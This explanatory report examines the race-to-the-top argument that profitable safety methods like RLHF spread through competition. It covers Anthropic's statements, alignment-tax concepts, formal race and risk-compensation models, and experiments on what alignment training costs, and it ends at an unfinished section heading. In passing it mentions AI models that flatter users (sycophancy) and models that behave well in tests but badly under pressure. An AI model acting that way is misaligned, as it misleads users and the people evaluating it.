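# The race-to-the-top argument for commercially valuable AI safety methods

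## What the argument says and what it replies to

The race-to-the-top argument is that competition can spread safety practices among AI companies. When one developer adopts a safer practice, its rivals match it because customers, recruits or the public come to prefer it. Proponents usually add that developers will widely adopt a safety method only if it doesn't make their products worse. If that is right, some of the most valuable safety work is also profitable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that turned language models into assistants people could talk to. The argument's best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He and his co-founders left OpenAI, a rival developer, at the end of 2020.

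Critics reply that commercially valuable safety methods also speed up AI development. Some go further and accuse companies of safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. Both sides are arguing about the same engineering, so this report describes it first.

### How human feedback trains an assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what text comes next, a stage they call pre-training. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. If given a question, it may write four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

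RLHF begins from there. The developer has the model write two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one (in some versions the person rates an answer from one to seven instead). After many thousands of such choices the developer fits a second model, the preference model, which takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual recipe ties these numbers to the choices by a short formula. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

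1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

When two options have equal scores, the preference model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance that people choose the higher-scoring option, and a three-point lead means about 95 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting it until these predictions agree with what people chose.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements is enough to train the assistant on many of them. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to produce odd text that the preference model overrates.

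The procedure can train for safety or for other qualities, depending on what the people comparing answers look for. If they pick the more useful answer, the assistant gets better at doing what the user asks, and this is helpfulness training. Picking the answer that better declines or redirects a harmful request is harmlessness training. Developers usually mix the two, and much of the later dispute is about which of them customers are paying for.

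In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that RLHF produces what people prefer after a brief look, which may differ from what they want in the long term. He did not think it made a model smarter. He said it "bridges the gap between the human and the model", and in doing so "unhobbles" a system that already had the ability. This takes relatively little computing power, because a strong pre-trained model already contains most of what it needs. Defenders of RLHF can point out that, on this account, it adds little raw capability, while critics can reply that it makes existing capability usable, which is what people buy.

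Anthropic also uses its own variant, Constitutional AI, which it first described in December 2022. An AI system does part of the judging by comparing answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments are used to train the preference model. Amodei described Constitutional AI as one of several tools, and said it reduces the need for human comparisons and gets more out of each one.

### The objection from speed

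In its simplest form, the objection is that work that makes AI more useful brings dangerous systems nearer by attracting money. An assistant that people enjoy using attracts paying customers, and the revenue and excitement attract investors. Companies spend the investment on larger models and rivals hurry to keep up, so systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe arrive after fewer years of work on how to control them. Writers on AI safety call this a capabilities externality, by analogy with a factory whose smoke falls on people who never bought its goods.

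The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith and RLHF works. Training could make an assistant more honest and careful, and the assistant's success could still shorten the time available for harder problems. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper advising public-interest institutions that support alignment work (technical work to make AI systems act as their developers intend), takes this possibility as a premise. It says that such work matters commercially as well as for safety, and that supporting it can have adverse effects.

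Critics can point out that a safety motive helped to produce GPT-3, one of the larger capability advances of its period. In Anthropic's recorded conversation among its co-founders, one of them recalls that RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the smaller ones were not smart enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a milder version in a footnote, that one motive for the scaling work was to get AI systems that could read and write, so that researchers could more easily train them to engage with human values. Members of the team that did this work led the training of GPT-3, the 2020 model that Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, have disagreed most sharply about whether other people would have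 made the same advance soon afterwards.

Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off in its essay. It wrote that good safety research needs large models, and that it must try hard not to let safety-motivated research speed the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. When Anthropic posted the essay on LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, one reader replied that the two ostensibly safety-minded companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already seemed to be speeding up hype and progress by racing each other.

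### Anthropic's reply of March 2023

The essay appeared on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic sorted its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at any sort of task, for instance through more efficient models or better reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. It includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the faults. Alignment science tests whether those methods work, by studying the inside of a network (mechanistic interpretability) or by deliberately attacking a model to expose its failures (red-teaming). Anthropic compared alignment capabilities research to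 a blue team that builds defences and alignment science to a red team that looks for the holes.

RLHF belongs to the middle category, alignment capabilities. Anthropic said that methods in this category are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", though they need not be, since a new algorithm may be inefficient or may become useful only with later models. It noted that people in the AI safety community often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given that it also generates economic value, and answered, "We believe that it was."

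The essay then gives three reasons. First, Constitutional AI, AI-generated evaluations, automated red-teaming and debate would have been impossible without earlier work on RLHF. Second, alignment training makes AI systems more honest and more corrigible (readier to accept correction), so they can help with alignment research. Third, showing that alignment work makes models more valuable to people "may also be useful for incentivizing AI developers to invest more" in making models safer and detecting failures.

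These reasons are not equally strong. Anthropic's own research shows that later safety techniques grew out of RLHF, but this establishes only that the method was useful to safety researchers. It may have been even more useful to everyone else. The point about AI assistance has the same weakness, because an honest and cooperative assistant will help someone build a more powerful model as readily as it will help a safety researcher. Only the last reason concerns what other companies will do. It states the race-to-the-top argument in one sentence, hedged with "may", and Anthropic named no developer that had spent more on safety because RLHF sold well.

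Anthropic defines alignment capabilities by what the research aims at, and helpfulness is among those aims. A critic can therefore fully accept that RLHF counts as safety research and still question whether it made the world safer.

By Anthropic's own account, the value of this reply depends on how hard the underlying problem is. The essay describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, and nobody should build them. Alignment capabilities work may be the company's most important contribution if the problem proves tractable, but it matters much less otherwise. Anthropic also acknowledged that the most pessimistic worlds might look like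 optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. One would therefore expect to see well-behaved chatbots in both kinds of world.

### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

The economic half of the argument is older than Anthropic. In a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape*, Paul Christiano (2019) used the phrase "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system. Wiktionary lists the talk as the phrase's first recorded use and records that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Christiano said people might compromise on alignment because there is some tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent.

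He saw two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can accept it, either because they care enough or because governments or agreements among companies get them to. Or researchers can reduce it, by making easily aligned algorithms more competitive or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use. The extremes described in LessWrong's reference entry *alignment tax* show why reducing it is attractive. In the best case there is no tax, because aligning the system doesn't reduce its performance, so no one has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. In the worst case alignment removes all the performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system.

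Defenders of RLHF say it does better than even the best case. If customers prefer the trained assistant, the alignment tax is negative, an "alignment bonus", and companies have a self-interested reason to adopt the method, whereas Christiano's first route relies on conscience and coordination. This appeals to anyone who doubts that rival companies will ever agree to bear the tax together.

In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that the tax in the scheme applies only to alignment and not to competence, which Christiano had put in a separate branch. RLHF makes the two hard to separate. If it gets a model to answer a question the model could already have answered, the model looks both better aligned and more competent, and no one can tell from a company's sales figures which improvement customers were paying for.

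### Amodei's statements

Amodei calls his version a "theory of change", meaning an account of how a company's actions lead to the result it hopes for. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he described the race to the top as an attempt to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". His first illustration was interpretability. Anthropic put an early team on it under Chris Olah, a co-founder, and published the results, although the work had no commercial application for three or four years. Other companies then started their own teams, some because they were inspired, he said, and some because they worried about appearances: "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." Recruiting also helped. When people joined Anthropic for its interpretability research, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had done so.

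His second illustration came when Fridman asked about OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that defines how the company's models should behave. Amodei likened it to Constitutional AI. In his account, Anthropic has a practice that it believes is more responsible and that also gives it a competitive advantage. Rivals discover the advantage and adopt the practice, so Anthropic loses its lead and has to find a new one, which keeps the race going. He argues that it doesn't matter who wins as long as everyone copies everyone else's good practices, whereas in a race to the bottom everybody loses no matter who wins.

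In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei gave Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as another example of the race to the top. It was the first published policy to set out which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability, and Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows other companies. A few months after that talk, Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted this race with one in which companies compete to release products as fast as possible without regard for the risks.

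Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* also lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. The aim is that developers "must compete" to build the safest and most secure systems. In the same passage, Anthropic calls building reliable systems a collective responsibility, "and the market agrees". That last phrase is a factual claim about customers, and the page gives no evidence for it.

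### A claim about methods and a claim about a company

These statements mix two arguments. The first is that a safety technique that costs companies little, or makes them money, will spread because rivals copy whatever works. It makes little difference who invented it, and the inventor could be a university group or a company with no product. RLHF fits this version well, since OpenAI could have used it in ChatGPT even if Anthropic had not existed.

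The other argument is that a careful firm that builds some of the most capable models can lead the others to adopt its practices, through the example it sets, the people it hires and the customers it wins. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei says explicitly that the way Anthropic competes in the market can set off the race to the top. This version also covers practices that earn nothing, such as interpretability in its early years. But it requires one more developer at the frontier, which adds to the pace of development, so the objection from speed applies to the company as a whole as well as to one technique.

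Anthropic argued in *Core views* that Constitutional AI and debate work only on large models, so the people who develop such methods need access to systems near the frontier. If that is true of safety methods generally, the supply of cheap ones depends on firms like Anthropic. But the spread of RLHF, the method with the clearest record of spreading, is no evidence that the industry needed a careful company at the frontier.

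A race to the top needs rivals to follow a company's safer choices, and OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's decision to delay Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the company held it back for roughly six months, in part because it did not want to start a race, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. Some replies on LessWrong gave Anthropic credit for this. Another commenter guessed, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard about Claude. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began without Anthropic.

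### The argument in six claims

Put in order, with the loose parts tightened, the argument for profitable safety methods comes to this.

1. *Developers widely adopt a safety method only if it does not make their products worse.* The evidence against this would be safeguards that cost money or performance and that competing firms took up anyway, with no law to force them. Amodei's interpretability story looks like such a case, unless the recruits it brought in count as a commercial return. "Worse" also needs a definition, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, has separated taxes on performance, on development effort and on time to release.

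2. *RLHF is such a method.* Lower scores on ability tests after training would count against it, as would customers who prefer the untrained model, or labelling bills that only the richest firms can meet. Anthropic's assistant experiments of 2021 and 2022 are the natural place to look. The claim has to hold for harmlessness training as well as for helpfulness training, because a company that gains from one and loses by the other can keep the first and skimp on the second.

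3. *Because it is competitive, it spreads.* Leading developers who did without it would be a plain counterexample. A subtler one would be developers who copied the helpfulness half and left the rest.

4. *What spreads makes products safer.* Here the damaging finding would be that safety scores rise only because models become more capable in general, or that trained models behave well in tests and badly under slight pressure. RLHF might also teach faults of its own, since it rewards whatever pleases a person at a glance. Anthropic was already listing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the failures of AI systems in 2023.

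5. *Its success raises the industry's norms.* If the profitable method spread while costly safeguards stayed where they were, this claim would be in trouble. Imitation is also hard to prove. As Philipp Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, a blog post of 2026, points out, similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not show that Anthropic caused them, because the same regulatory pressure could have produced them all. Better evidence would be rivals who moved soon after one company did, before any law was in prospect, or insiders who describe how the decision came about.

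6. *These gains outweigh the speed-up.* An estimate that RLHF brought dangerous systems forward by years would count heavily against this, and one of a few weeks would help it. The difficulty of the problem matters as much. In the LessWrong discussion a member of Anthropic's staff put the company's collective view close to an even spread over its scenarios, and called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one "absolutely terrifying". Another commenter drew the conclusion that critics usually draw: what it makes sense to do in an optimistic world, such as scaling models quickly, is dangerous in a pessimistic one.

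The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. Without the first, it has no reason to favour profitable methods over costly ones, though RLHF could still have done good. Without the fourth, there is nothing worth spreading. The company version depends most on the fifth and does not need the second, since a firm might lead by example with practices that lose money.

The second and sixth claims are also in tension. The more RLHF improves a product, the faster rivals adopt it, and the more money and competition it brings into the field. A strong result showing that alignment training pays therefore supports the claim about adoption but weakens the claim about net benefit, because a defender who cites it must show that the benefits outweigh a larger speed-up.

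## What models of competition predict

The plausibility of the argument's first claim depends on what a developer gives up to use a safety method, and when. Jan Leike defined his three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

### Three taxes, and which a market will bear

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the same model before alignment training. Developers usually measure it as a drop in test scores. Leike proposed a measure closer to money: the extra computing power the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to get back to its old standard. If it has to write two answers to every request and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to write four answers to a tenth of requests and one to the rest, the computing bill rises by 30 per cent. (Leike's post gives 40, which counts the answer the model would have written anyway.)

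A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment before release, such as wages for the people who compare answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained version of GPT-3, cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on the size of the model, so its share of the total should shrink as models get larger. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to align a pre-trained model well enough to release it. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubted that the shorter time would last, since models will need new training methods when their work is hard for people to judge.

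Leike's reasoning about competition mostly concerns performance taxes. If rivals start with equally good pre-trained models, customers who miss a lost ability can switch to another provider, which is easy for firms that rent models through a programming interface. He thought even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike warned that the products differed in other ways too. The other two taxes also deter investment, but a firm incurs them once per model and can spread them over all its customers, whereas a performance tax applies to every answer.

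Which tax matters most also depends on the type of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn nearly the same distinction, between systems that compete on performance, on cost and on date. If the first project to reach some threshold wins everything, a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, 100 days hardly matter, and price and quality determine which systems win.

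Some uses of AI don't face competition. Leike argued that a model doing alignment research does not have to compete for customers, so a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable. If the research would otherwise cost 1 per cent of a new system's development budget, a 1,000 per cent tax raises it to only 11 per cent. For AI products, Gooen (2026) suggests in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that a developer could reserve expensive, specially safeguarded AI for the under 1 per cent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If those tasks were 1 per cent of the total and cost ten times as much, the average bill would rise by 9 per cent. This works only if the developer can recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand.

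### A rule for adoption

A simple rule captures the commercial reasoning. A developer adopts a method if

usefulness gained + safety premium > cost

The safety premium is the extra money or loyalty that buyers give in return for safety they can see. The numbers below are invented, and their unit could be dollars per customer per month.

| Method | Usefulness gained | Safety premium | Cost | Net gain |
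|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the assistant more useful | 10 | 0 | 2 | +8 |
| A safeguard that few buyers care about | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| The same safeguard when more buyers care | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Developers would adopt the first method even if no buyer cared about safety, so its spread is not evidence of demand for safety, however much safer it makes the product. If a careful company's example has changed the industry's norms, the change has to appear as a higher premium, which would lead developers to adopt a safeguard they used to reject even though its cost had not changed. The cost condition matters because engineers who cut the safeguard's cost from 3 to below 1 would also make it worth adopting, without any change in values.

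Under the same rule, the first firm to adopt the safeguard loses 2 while the premium is 1. It may accept the loss if it expects its example to raise the premium by making buyers notice that other products lack the safeguard. The firm keeps losing 2 until the premium rises, which may never happen. If it rises enough, rivals can adopt the safeguard at a profit. Once every product has the safeguard, it no longer makes any of them stand out, and any remaining premium is a penalty for dropping it. Amodei's remark that no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor describes that kind of penalty.

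### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio (2024), in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argued that researchers should look for methods like the one in the table's first row. It assumed that the financial incentives to build more capable AI are too strong to resist. If a method made AI safe and also improved it so much that nobody could compete without it, those same incentives would push developers to adopt it. They would still have to trade some safety against some performance, but they could have more of both than before. AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which it said leading developers adopted because they had to, "likely not out of a heartfelt concern for AI x-risk" (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). AE Studio called RLHF imperfect and doubted that the method would work for much more capable systems.

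Several readers replied that RLHF mixes helpfulness training with harmlessness training. Suppose helpfulness training earns a developer 8, as in the table, and harmlessness training loses 2. Developers would adopt the package, which earns 6, but a developer who could separate the two would earn 8 by using only helpfulness training. One commenter guessed that telling the people who judge a real model's answers to ignore harm would probably not damage the model's abilities, and might improve them. AE Studio accepted that some techniques can serve either safety or ability, depending on how a developer uses them, and said it was mainly interested in techniques that improve both inseparably. RLHF looks more like a technique that developers can adjust to serve either one. AE Studio's other existing example, rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, is a better candidate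 for improving both inseparably, although a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed training its o1 models that way.

Another commenter objected that people use "alignment tax" both for how much alignment work reduces AI's usefulness on average and for how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if safe transformative AI remained much harder to build. AE Studio agreed, but answered that a sufficiently good technique would draw ambitious developers towards the safe design. Nobody has yet found such a technique, and the success of chatbots is little evidence that anyone will.

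### Where a safety premium might come from

The table takes the premium as given, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives one from the harm accidents do to firms. It models one company that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined, so it has a reason to buy additional safety training, including from the provider.

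In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that lowers its accident costs also takes sales from its rivals, which is a gain to the firm but not to the industry. The formulas imply that with three firms whose products are halfway to being interchangeable, each firm values a cut in its own costs about 1.7 times as highly as the industry would. This is a small race to the top, but it is limited even within the model, because more competitors also mean lower profits, which can reduce total spending on safety. The provider, the firm in Anthropic's or OpenAI's position, may invest too little because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

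This result doesn't settle the larger argument because it depends on two assumptions. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only everyday failures that more training data can reduce. A travel agency has a clear reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would harm everyone, including people who aren't its customers.

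### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

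In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it wins, which is one case in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the price balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

and a team chooses complete safety whenever this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams push it to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

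The formula also covers methods that reduce the score a team gives up for each unit of safety. Halving that loss is algebraically the same as doubling μ, and for the two hostile teams it cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero. When each team knows its own capability, the risk falls from 67 to 33 per cent, and when every team knows everyone's capability, it falls from 67 to 42. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommended research into kinds of AI where there is little to gain by taking risks. Of the formal results, this one gives the most support to Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment tax. But the objection from speed cannot arise in the model, because teams cannot use a better safety method to build something more powerful and it makes no difference when anyone finishes.

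Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. That would be a problem for companies that lead by being open. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model. According to Emery-Xu's summary, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race.

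### When one firm slows down

The company version of the argument depends on rivals responding to restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff, because a rival's disaster would harm them anyway. But according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, the model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too.

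Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if the limit applied to all. Requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas the common limit lowers it to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents his results as illustrations.

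In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race game. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which could spread either restraint or recklessness. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a game do not answer to a board or investors. Still, this finding is a reason to be wary of any theory in which followers copy the leader's caution, because the company furthest behind may be the least willing to do so.

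### Risk compensation

A safer method can also make a developer willing to build a more capable system. Suppose each unit of capability adds 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk, and a developer plans to build a system with 10 units, for a total risk of 10 per cent. A new method then halves the risk per unit. If the developer stays at 10 units, the risk falls to 5 per cent. If it builds 16 units, the risk is 8 per cent. At 20 units the risk is back to 10 per cent, and at 25 it is 12.5 per cent, higher than it was before the new method.

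This is risk compensation, which economists have studied in car drivers since the 1970s. The economist Philip Trammell applied it to AI in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) and named RLHF as a possible case, since it makes models more reliable and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. In his model a developer chooses capability *C* to maximise

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

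where *S* is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is how much the developer values the outcome if everyone survives, and *k* is the value of a world without the AI, on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero. The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI at all if *S* is smaller than *k*.

If *k* is zero, capability rises in proportion to safety work, and the chance of survival stays at about 37 per cent. If *k* is positive, as it is for anyone who prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* equal to 1, doubling safety work *S* from 2 to 4 triples the chosen capability from 1 to 3 and lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 per cent.

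The result is this extreme because capability in the model has no upper limit. If capability is capped at 3 and safety work doubles again, to 8, the developer cannot raise capability any further, and the chance of survival rises to 69 per cent. Trammell compares this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. The first improvements made flying worth the risk, and later ones made each flight much safer.

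The effect depends on how much fear of accidents is holding developers back today. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the post, doubted that it was holding them back much. If companies are already going at full speed, a safer method cannot make them go faster, so none of its safety benefit is lost. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more once systems offer enormous benefits and pose large risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports a similar result from a model of rival states. In the model, safety improvements reliably reduce total risk only when the technology is already fairly safe, and they start to help sooner when the rivals are bitter enemies.

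Critics of RLHF therefore cannot claim that companies in a given period race regardless of the danger and also that RLHF made them bolder by calming their fear. If companies do race regardless, RLHF can still speed them up by bringing in revenue. If fear restrains them, a method that calms it is a real concern.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady pace. Both risk losing everything whenever the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms race if that danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress favours the careful outcome, though it never rules out a race, while making it less dangerous to get ahead favours racing. A method like RLHF could plausibly have both of these opposing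 effects, by helping safety research and by making premature systems look less alarming.

A developer decides how far to go based on how safe it believes a method is. In the numerical example, suppose the method cuts the risk per unit only from 1 point to 0.8, but the developer believes it has cut it to 0.5 and goes to 20 units. The total risk is then 16 per cent. Trammell notes that overestimating what additional safety work achieves makes compensation worse. RLHF may encourage such overestimates because it trains a model on how good its answers look to people. Trammell also gives a reason for optimism, which is that developers take time to respond, and the method reduces risk until they do. He expected compensation to be only partial in most cases.

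### A tax that changes with capability

All these calculations treat the cost of safety as fixed for a given method. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets it vary with how powerful the technology is. Some problems, such as fire in tall buildings, stay cheap to handle once a solution like fire-resistant materials is found. Others, like computer security, need continual spending because each advance opens new ways to attack. He asks how high the required safety spending rises relative to capability spending, how suddenly, for how long, and where it settles. If it never exceeds 0.1 per cent of capability spending, companies should manage without much trouble. If it reaches a thousand times capability spending, they will need very serious coordination.

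In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax will peak when AI is somewhat or moderately better than people. In that period, AI may automate capability research well before safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. The tax should be low for systems about as smart as people, which have limited means of causing an existential catastrophe on their own. It should fall after the peak, for strongly superintelligent systems, because by then researchers or moderately superintelligent AI will have worked out much of the theory. He says he is not very confident in any of this.

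If Cotton-Barratt is right, RLHF succeeded commercially while the safety tax was low. Companies learned from weak systems that a safety method can be profitable, and that lesson may not hold when the tax is high. He wants more political work now so that companies and governments can coordinate on accepting a high tax later. Defenders of the race to the top could answer that firms with experience of competing over safety will find this coordination easier. The adoption rule gives them little support, since a firm can gain 8 from a useful method for years without ever having taken a loss to adopt a safeguard.

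### Why the models cannot settle it

Nobody has measured most of the quantities these results depend on. One is how much worry about accidents restrains today's companies, which determines the sign of Trammell's result. Gan chose the strength of competition in his model so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. If the period he studies is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that share.

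The models also fit RLHF badly. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety compete for the same money. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at a rate that neither firm can alter. But a single RLHF training run makes a product better and, in some respects, safer, and critics of RLHF object to how the revenue is used afterwards. A model of RLHF would need to include a safety method that attracts investment and an estimate of how much faster that investment brings dangerous systems.

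These models also leave out norms. In Tsoy's model, one firm's example does not make customers care more about safety, and in Gan's, customers have no effect on a company's final payoff. The fifth claim requires that a leader's example can raise the safety premium, which has to be judged from what companies, buyers and employees have done.

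## Experiments on what alignment training costs

The numbers in the adoption table were invented. Since 2021, developers and academics have measured some of the real values, usually by giving a model the same ability tests before and after alignment training. These experiments provide most of the evidence for the second claim, that RLHF does not make products worse.

### Small models lose, large models gain

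Anthropic's first experiment used a prompt, a much simpler method than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put the same 4,600-word prompt before every request to seven models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. None of them shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

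The team tested the prompt's effect on coding with models given extra training on Python. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two sets of short programming problems, the smaller models solved significantly fewer problems with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. That loss is hard to interpret, because changing the layout of the questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

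The next year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied a stronger intervention, RLHF, to models of the same seven sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

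After alignment training, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored lower on a wide range of tests, which covered general knowledge, science, reading and commonsense. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their untuned versions on zero-shot tests, where the model sees only the question, except on the trivia quiz TriviaQA. They did as well as the untuned versions on few-shot tests, where several solved examples come first.

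Solved examples show an untuned model what the questioner wants, and RLHF adds nothing to the score when they are provided. The gain from RLHF on tests without examples therefore looks like a better grasp of the request rather than new knowledge, which fits Amodei's remark that RLHF bridges a gap between the human and the model.

The coding results support the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python and gave them RLHF on ordinary dialogue, which contained almost no code. The larger models then solved more HumanEval problems, presumably because they followed instructions better. The gains were modest, and a model without RLHF did slightly better when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage, though a fully helpful assistant would try to write correct code anyway.

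Bai and colleagues concluded that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". They added that researchers who worked only with small models would have drawn the opposite lesson, an example that supports Anthropic's view that safety research needs large models. But they note in a footnote that nearly all the human comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models were therefore learning from judgments of text unlike their own, which weakens the point about size.

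### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

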